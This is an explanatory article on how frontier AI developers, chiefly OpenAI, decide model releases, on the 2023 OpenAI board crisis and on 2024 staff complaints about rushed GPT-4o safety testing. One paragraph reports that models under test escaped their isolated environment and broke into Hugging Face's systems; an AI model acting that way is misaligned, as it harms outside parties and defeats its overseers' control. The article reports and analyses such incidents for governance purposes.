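# Public criticism of AI developers' release decisions by their own directors and researchers, and what it changed

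## How a frontier AI model is released, and who can object

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers decide for themselves whether, when and to whom to release a new model, and with what safeguards, within limits set by a few recent laws. Since 2023, a number of people with ties to the companies have publicly criticized these release decisions, usually because they thought the company was moving too fast. Some of these affiliated critics sat on the board. Others were current or former employees, or had tested the company's models under contract. The earliest well-known case began with a research paper that an OpenAI director co-wrote in 2023, and the latest cases include resignations in 2026.

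The weight such criticism deserves depends partly on what the critic could see, which depends on how a release works.

### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company documented most of the steps. Engineers first train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, initially on large amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. They save copies, called checkpoints, during training, and testing starts on these before training ends.

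The tests are of two broad kinds. Capability tests measure what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it. Safety tests measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to trick it, and stays within the task a user gave it. Staff then compare the capability results with the company's safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and the safeguards required at each level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

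OpenAI's framework covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A product can therefore fully satisfy the framework and still draw reasonable criticism, for example over its effect on lonely or distressed users.

OpenAI first screens a model with automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Its warning score is 31%, the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. Slower tests can follow, such as laboratory studies or long trials supervised by experts. In one trial, OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and no hints. Astra produced a working attack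 after 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a first for the company. It rated the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement.

A fixed launch date can squeeze the work most at this stage. Tests mean little unless they run on something close to the final model, which exists only late in the process, and outside testers often cannot start until then. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who spoke for the company's preparedness work, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That is a fair answer for automated tests,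 but a weaker one for a laboratory study, which cannot be rushed.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether people could still monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra. It had "a limited amount of testing time," according to OpenAI's system card, and did not complete the part of the evaluation in which the model acts over many steps. The cause could have been the institute's own staffing rather than haste by OpenAI. Instead of waiting for more evidence, a developer can assume the worse answer. OpenAI did this in biology, where it treated Astra as High while noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

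The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. Under the framework, the group receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It cannot block a release, and OpenAI states that it has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. The same executive therefore answers for the product schedule and accepts the remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

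The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety work because it expects the others to.

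A developer writes and interprets its own framework and can amend it, including the thresholds. This is why so many disputes about releases are over whether a company has kept to its own rules. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls to match. In August 2026, when Astra seemed likely to reach that level, the company paused a good deal of training and research. It was also rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Other developers have such rules too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring provisions on the timing of tests, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

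Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done, the company's head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

When a developer decides to release a model, it normally publishes a system card (some companies say model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders have to rely mainly on this card, which is a summary. OpenAI withheld parts of its internal safeguards report on Astra that might help attackers. Developers can also change a card after launch. OpenAI clarified the alignment sections of Astra's card six days after the model's release, and after 19 days it corrected results from a health test that it had run with the wrong configuration.

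Release rarely happens all at once. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to its chosen testers before a wider group of defenders. Staged release is part of a broader approach called iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear in use. Supporters think real-world use exposes faults that no laboratory would find, but the obvious objection is that the public then does some of the testing.

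Staff use a model long before the public does, and since the summer of 2026 giving them access has looked like a release decision of its own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before it moved to outside users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow releases.

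### Who oversees the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board was still in charge during the board crisis of 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, and the business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Fletcher School explains that this type of company must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders.

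The Foundation held 26% of the Group at the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control comes from special rights to appoint all of the Group's directors and to replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit also has a veto over new model releases, one of several commitments that came out of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The strength of this check depends on who sits on the two boards. At the reorganisation, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the Group's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee, attended the Group's board meetings without a vote, and OpenAI promised that a second director would move to the same position within a year.

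Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit owns or controls it. The company gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. A Google researcher who objects to a release can go to management but has no separate nonprofit board to appeal to.

### What critics know, and what speaking costs them

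The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses open to people who think their organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or object, which he called voice. The possibility that someone might leave gives their objections weight, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most demanding critics. A public resignation combines exit and voice. It gets attention that an internal memo would not, but the person who resigns can no longer use the threat of leaving to influence the organisation. Hirschman also saw that exit is incomplete when an organisation's output affects everybody. A researcher who resigns because they believe a model endangers the public is still exposed to that danger.

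A serving director has the most formal power and therefore the least obvious reason to speak publicly. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee can demand further reports. But directors largely see what management prepares for them. They owe the organisation a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in its interests with care and loyalty, and they must keep board business confidential. Publicly criticising a product is hard to reconcile with that duty at an ordinary company, but the conflict is less clear at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, stresses that the Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A director might argue that public criticism serves the mission even if it hurts sales. Colleagues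 may disagree, and the director may lose their seat and their vote.

Current employees know less about the final decision but often more about the work behind it. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. They may also report suspected breaches of the framework internally. Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can repeat outside the company, and many hold shares whose value depends on its success, which gives them a financial reason to stay quiet. An employee who speaks out risks losing their job, their colleagues' trust and probably any influence on the next release. The law offers some protection, including the whistleblower provisions in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

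Former employees no longer have to fear dismissal, but they remain under confidentiality obligations, may still own shares, and in some cases have signed non-disparagement agreements that forbid them to criticise the company. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in the spring can describe the culture and the incentives, but cannot say from experience how the company tested a model in the autumn. Criticism may also bring them an audience or a new career. Adler went on to co-found Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI. He now has a professional interest in the subject, though that is no reason to discount his criticism.

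OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give four outside organisations access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. The terms restrict how the evaluators can use this access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Beyond these written terms, contracted evaluators depend on the developer for access, and one that embarrasses the developer may not be invited back.

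Researchers at rival companies have the technical skill to read a system card critically and to test a product once it is public, but they cannot see the developer's internal debate. They risk comparatively little by speaking out, because they are not criticizing their own employer, which may benefit. They may face an awkward reply, however, if their own company's record is no better.

### Channels, and degrees of independence

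A critic's choice of channel affects how much they can say and who will notice. A research paper has room for evidence and qualifications but takes months and reaches few people. A social media post takes minutes, has no editor, and can set off a week of news coverage. A newspaper essay falls between the two, with an editor to challenge its claims and a general audience. The signatories of an open letter share the risk, but they must all accept the wording.

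A critic who complains to a regulator can hand over documents that it might be unlawful to publish, and the public may never learn of the complaint. A complaint is more useful when the regulator has something specific to enforce, as the California and Delaware attorneys general do in OpenAI's case, where they secured 20 concessions by Not For Private Gain's count. Someone who testifies to a legislature or court faces penalties for lying under oath, and a confidentiality agreement is generally a poor defence against a subpoena. Companies also rely on reports from outside. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, lists both escalation by employees and notification from regulators or the press as ways of detecting a safety incident.

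News reports often call critics and evaluators "independent", but they are independent to different degrees. A professor who has never taken money from an AI company is independent in the strongest sense, but will usually know only what the company has published. People who know more learned it by working for a developer, sitting on its board or accepting its conditions for access. Asking who pays the critic, who can edit the findings and what the critic stands to lose is more useful than asking whether the critic is independent.

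People also move between these positions. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where the evaluator METR began as a project. Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, welcomed the appointment as a way to strengthen the board's oversight.

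## A director's paper and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, co-published a research paper that compared the company unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. A month later Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Early press reports linked the two events closely. Witnesses have since testified about the crisis, in depositions in 2025 and at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They gave more weight to Altman's reaction to the paper than to the paper itself, and more still to a long dispute over what he told the board.

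### The theory of costly signals

Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, as advice for policymakers, and most of it has nothing to do with OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies that compete over AI can show that they mean what they say, and how others can judge whether they do. A state that misreads a rival's intentions might escalate a conflict that neither side wanted.

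Their answer draws on existing research on costly signals, which are statements or actions that expose the sender to a political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down or break their word. Because an insincere sender would be reluctant to risk that loss, an observer can learn more from such a signal than from an ordinary promise. The authors distinguish four kinds, which differ mainly in when the sender bears the loss and whether they can recover any of it.

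Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that will notice if the sender breaks it. A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises to test and evaluate its models.

Sunk costs are incurred when the commitment is made. A large investment in facilities for testing AI systems is an example, since the money is already spent whatever happens next.

Installment costs are incurred in the future. For example, a company or government might agree to let others verify its AI systems over a long period, or to keep records of how it uses the AI chips in its data centres.

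Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them through later actions. The paper's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. Such a model may be expensive to develop, but the developer could save money later when finding and correcting faults.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude

The report's case study of companies that build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, caused the trouble. It compares two attempts to signal that a company is careful.

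OpenAI published a system card when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful in convincing a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. They thought OpenAI's other actions had overshadowed it, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier.

OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which many OpenAI customers were already using, and the authors presume that the company therefore saw no need to test it in as much detail as GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a hit, other technology companies feared falling behind and looked for ways to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" that let products through more quickly. The authors think this looks very much like the race to the bottom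 that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also mention complaints about copyright, working conditions for the people who label training data, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The authors took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged. They considered the signal credible because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to send it, and they classed that lost revenue as an installment cost.

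The evidence that ChatGPT hurried OpenAI's rivals is fairly good. Google introduced a "green lane" for faster internal review, which is firmer evidence than reports of anxious executives. But a faster review is not necessarily worse, and the change does not prove that Google released anything harmful that its old rules would have stopped.

It is also unclear what OpenAI should have done differently. Its rivals were reacting to ChatGPT's popularity, so a detailed system card for ChatGPT would probably not have slowed them down. A later or smaller launch might have, but OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular, and another company could have had a similar success soon afterwards. The case study is more convincing as an account of what the launch set off than as evidence that OpenAI was reckless at the time.

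The release of ChatGPT exposes a gap in how developers think about releases. OpenAI's customers already had access to the underlying model, but from November 2022 anyone could talk to it on a free web page. A safety review triggered only by a new model would not have covered the release that did most to speed up the industry.

Anthropic's restraint is harder to assess. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is holding back a finished product or still finishing it. Nobody knows what an early Claude would have earned, and a young company may gain more from a reputation for caution than from a few months of sales. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner considered the commercial motive and rejected it, arguing that Anthropic wanted to promote norms for the whole industry. They may be right, but the delay alone is not enough to establish Anthropic's motive. Some people in the AI safety community suspect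 that OpenAI heard about Claude anyway and that this encouraged it to launch ChatGPT. That is a guess, but if it is correct, the delay did little to prevent a race.

The delay also fits poorly in the category of installment costs, which the report's own summary describes as costs that the sender will incur in the future. Anthropic incurred its cost while it held Claude back, and incurred no more after releasing it. Its restraint was some evidence of the company's intentions in early 2023 but did not bind it afterwards.

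Anthropic's later record is mixed. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* summarizes one critic's argument that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and later released models at the frontier. But in April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and gave only selected partners access to it. Anthropic thus combined the two signals that the case study had contrasted.

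### Altman's objection and the effort to remove Toner

According to the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter, Altman confronted Toner about the paper and argued that her words were harmful to the company. He then reportedly tried, without her knowledge, to get other directors to remove her. The effort backfired when some of them concluded that Altman had tried to mislead one director into thinking that another supported removing her.

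Altman allegedly misreported the views of Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018. Heath (2026) published extracts from the depositions in Musk's case in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. In hers, McCauley confirmed that one incident behind Altman's dismissal was his false claim that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, also disliked the paper. He was a director and later voted to dismiss Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he recalled that the article praised Anthropic. He called it a strange thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave, and Sutskever had supported the idea at least at one point.

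Every seat mattered because the board was small. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which left six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They could not agree on new members. In extracts from her testimony that Heath published, Toner said that Altman was stalling on adding an expert in AI safety and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. Before the dismissal, OpenAI considered safety experts including Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks.

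The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, concluded that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Gwern argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Altman would have had that majority, three votes out of five, only if Sutskever sided with him and Brockman. He had some reason to expect this, since Sutskever had told him he supported removing Toner. Altman does not seem to have known that Sutskever wanted to remove him too.

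An earlier episode makes Gwern's reading more plausible. In April 2023, six months before the paper came out, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. The conflict concerned Quora's product Poe, which gave users access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company that trained its own competing models, and that this clearly did not apply to D'Angelo. Brockman then gave a different reason for removing him. It seemed to Toner that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

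### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever's plans also predated the paper. He testified in his deposition that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until directors who were obviously friendly with Altman lost their majority on the board. He confirmed this at the trial and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

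In the autumn of 2023 the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting material. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most, and possibly all, of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to The Verge (2026), Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

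The four directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November and announced the decision the next day. Altman learned of it on a video call minutes before the announcement. In its public statement the board accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Murati became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

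The directors lost the staff's support almost at once. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives told them that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had just offered Altman a new research team that the employees could join. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever has since said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and Murati testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

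The letter is good evidence that the directors had lost control, but weaker evidence that they were wrong about Altman. The staff did not know the directors' reasons, and a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, was at risk. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, wanted him back, partly because she did not trust the process the board had followed.

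Toner's conduct during those days made the directors' position harder to defend. Sutskever recalls that when executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, she answered that it would be consistent. He agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but did not think this was such a case. He also testified that the board briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side approached the other first, but recalled that Toner supported the idea more than any other director. Whatever the plan's merits, her support for it was especially damaging because she had just praised Anthropic in print.

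On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and he had returned by the following day. Toner and McCauley resigned. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, led a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. In December, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic during the crisis, as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

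### What the board did not know

Toner gave her first long account of Altman's firing in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was the release of ChatGPT, which she said the board learned about on Twitter.

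Toner must have meant the outside directors when she said "the board", since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also members. Her testimony at the 2026 trial is consistent with the podcast but calmer. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she first saw ChatGPT in screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is not neutral, since Musk's side called her as a witness and its lawyers represent her, but she and Toner agree on the main point.

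Altman may have thought that a new way of using an existing model did not need the board's attention. That would have been reasonable for a research preview in November 2022, but it would not explain the directors' other complaints, which concern GPT-4 and the procedure for approving it.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed risky releases. According to Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. This test is the clearest case of someone bypassing a safety review, and the directors' complaint against Altman was that he had not told them about it.

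The evidence is thinner for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI announced in November 2023, and much of it depends on Murati's account. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley confirmed that the directors had seen screenshots in which Altman claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need this review. Sutskever included the allegation in his memo, but he had heard it from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal advice was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review after all. He did not withdraw the allegation, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

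The directors could perhaps have found out more themselves. Gwern lists an account by an outside GPT-4 tester who noticed that the board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know how easily users could jailbreak it. Toner testified that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022. Directors can learn something from a demonstration, although the company chooses what to show them.

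Some of the complaints were unrelated to models. Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, and the directors learned this only after D'Angelo asked how the fund worked. Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* notes his answer that he did not benefit from the fund.

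Altman rejects the directors' account as a whole. At the trial in May 2026, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised the board's handling of his removal. Sutskever, one of his opponents, partly agreed, calling the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

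### Whether safety or speed was the cause

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

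WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

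Outsiders cannot check these conclusions, because OpenAI released the summary without the underlying report. Zilis complained about this at the trial. Taylor sat on the committee that oversaw the review, and Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

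The sworn testimony supports WilmerHale's finding but makes it look narrower. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the dismissal, including problems with honesty and candour, and that no single action had. McCauley, in the deposition extracts that Heath published, confirmed six factors:

- the failure to add an AI safety expert to the board
- Altman's statement that the joint safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements
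- the undisclosed test in India
- the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board
- the misrepresentation of McCauley's views about Toner
- the claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

McCauley agreed to each of these when a lawyer put them to her, so the lawyer chose them and she did not rank them, but four of the six concern how OpenAI released or reviewed a model. The directors believed they could not rely on what Altman told them about the checks. In the podcast transcript *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner says that his inaccurate information made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the company's safety processes were working. The directors do not seem to have thought that ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo was too dangerous to release.

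The directors therefore did not dismiss Altman for moving too fast, but it would be misleading to conclude that safety had nothing to do with it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Piedmont Exedra, he believed a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume that both allegations were true.

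### Cause, occasion or pretext

The paper did not cause Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had been considering it since at least the autumn of 2022, and most of the incidents on McCauley's list happened before the paper came out. Toner said in the podcast that the press had "way overplayed" the paper. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he began lying to some of them in late October to push her out.

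The paper prompted that last episode, which probably did affect the outcome. Until then, the directors had mostly been trying to establish what Altman had said about company business, often from other people's reports. Now he had apparently misquoted one of them to another, and they could check that by talking to each other. The episode also made delay riskier, because they would have lost a vote if Altman had succeeded.

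It is harder to say whether the paper was also Altman's pretext for attacking Toner. The attempt to remove D'Angelo in April suggests that Altman wanted a more compliant board before the paper appeared. But a chief executive could be sincerely angry when a director praises a competitor in print, and Sutskever, who had no wish to protect Altman, thought the paper was close to improper. Altman could well have had both motives. The serious charge against him is that he misrepresented McCauley's opinion, which would be just as serious if his anger was sincere.

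### Should a director publish such criticism?

The best defence of Toner is that OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners to make a profit for. If ChatGPT had started a race that made AI more dangerous, an honest analysis of that race served the mission. Toner also wrote for policymakers as a CSET researcher, and the case study covered matters outsiders could see, such as a published system card and rival companies' reactions.

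But readers could not be expected to treat Toner as an ordinary researcher. When a director says that her company's safety document failed as a signal, people will suspect that she knows more than she has written. Her fellow directors may wonder whether she will publish details of their next discussion. Toner could also have made her point on the board, where she could question Altman in meetings and had one of six votes. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its connection with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. This indirect link to Anthropic does not weaken the paper's argument, but it gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the paper.

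On balance, Toner was entitled to publish the analysis, but doing so was a poor use of her position. The passage on OpenAI was a small part of a long report, and her co-authors could have written it without her, or the three of them could have used a different example. Her objections to how OpenAI handled releases were far stronger than anything in the paper. They concerned missing and inaccurate information about safety reviews. While she was a director, she could not publish these objections and could act on them only through the board.

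Toner and McCauley eventually made a public argument from that experience in *The Economist* in May 2024, when they no longer had votes on OpenAI's board. According to Hetzner, they wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They had concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Toner stayed at CSET, which made her its interim executive director in September 2025.

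## GPT-4o and the OpenAI departures of 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold realistic spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. By then, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had left the board. Over the next few months, the company's critics were mostly employees and former employees. Some thought OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests. Others objected to how it treated safety research, or to contracts that had stopped former employees from criticizing it.

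### A week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then months old. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had completed the framework's evaluations in one week. Three anonymous people familiar with the work said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

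OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, whom the Post did not name, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Afterwards, he recalled, the team said, "Let's not do it again." He had foreseen the problem and in April agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff also rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

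The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so it could send invitations without assuming the newest version would pass. But the plan could help only if the evaluators recognised a problem within the week. An ambiguous result that needed a follow-up study would have been much harder to act on.

The employees who complained were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. They had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report that it was dangerous in any of the ways the framework covers. Their objection is reasonable even if the model was safe, because OpenAI would rely on the same procedure for later models that might not be.

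Held said OpenAI initially kept some multimedia features out of the release for further safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the company postponed the voice feature until the autumn. OpenAI also told senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks, according to the Press Herald (2024). The number of experts does not resolve the complaint, which was about how much time the testers had.

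### From six months to days

Testing times seem to have stayed short. In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

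These figures measure slightly different things, so they shouldn't be used to calculate a percentage fall. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release. The week for GPT-4o covers one set of evaluations, on a model whose earlier iteration the team had already tested, and the figure for o3 is the time that some of its testers were given. But testing time clearly fell, and OpenAI explained the change by pointing to automation instead of denying it.

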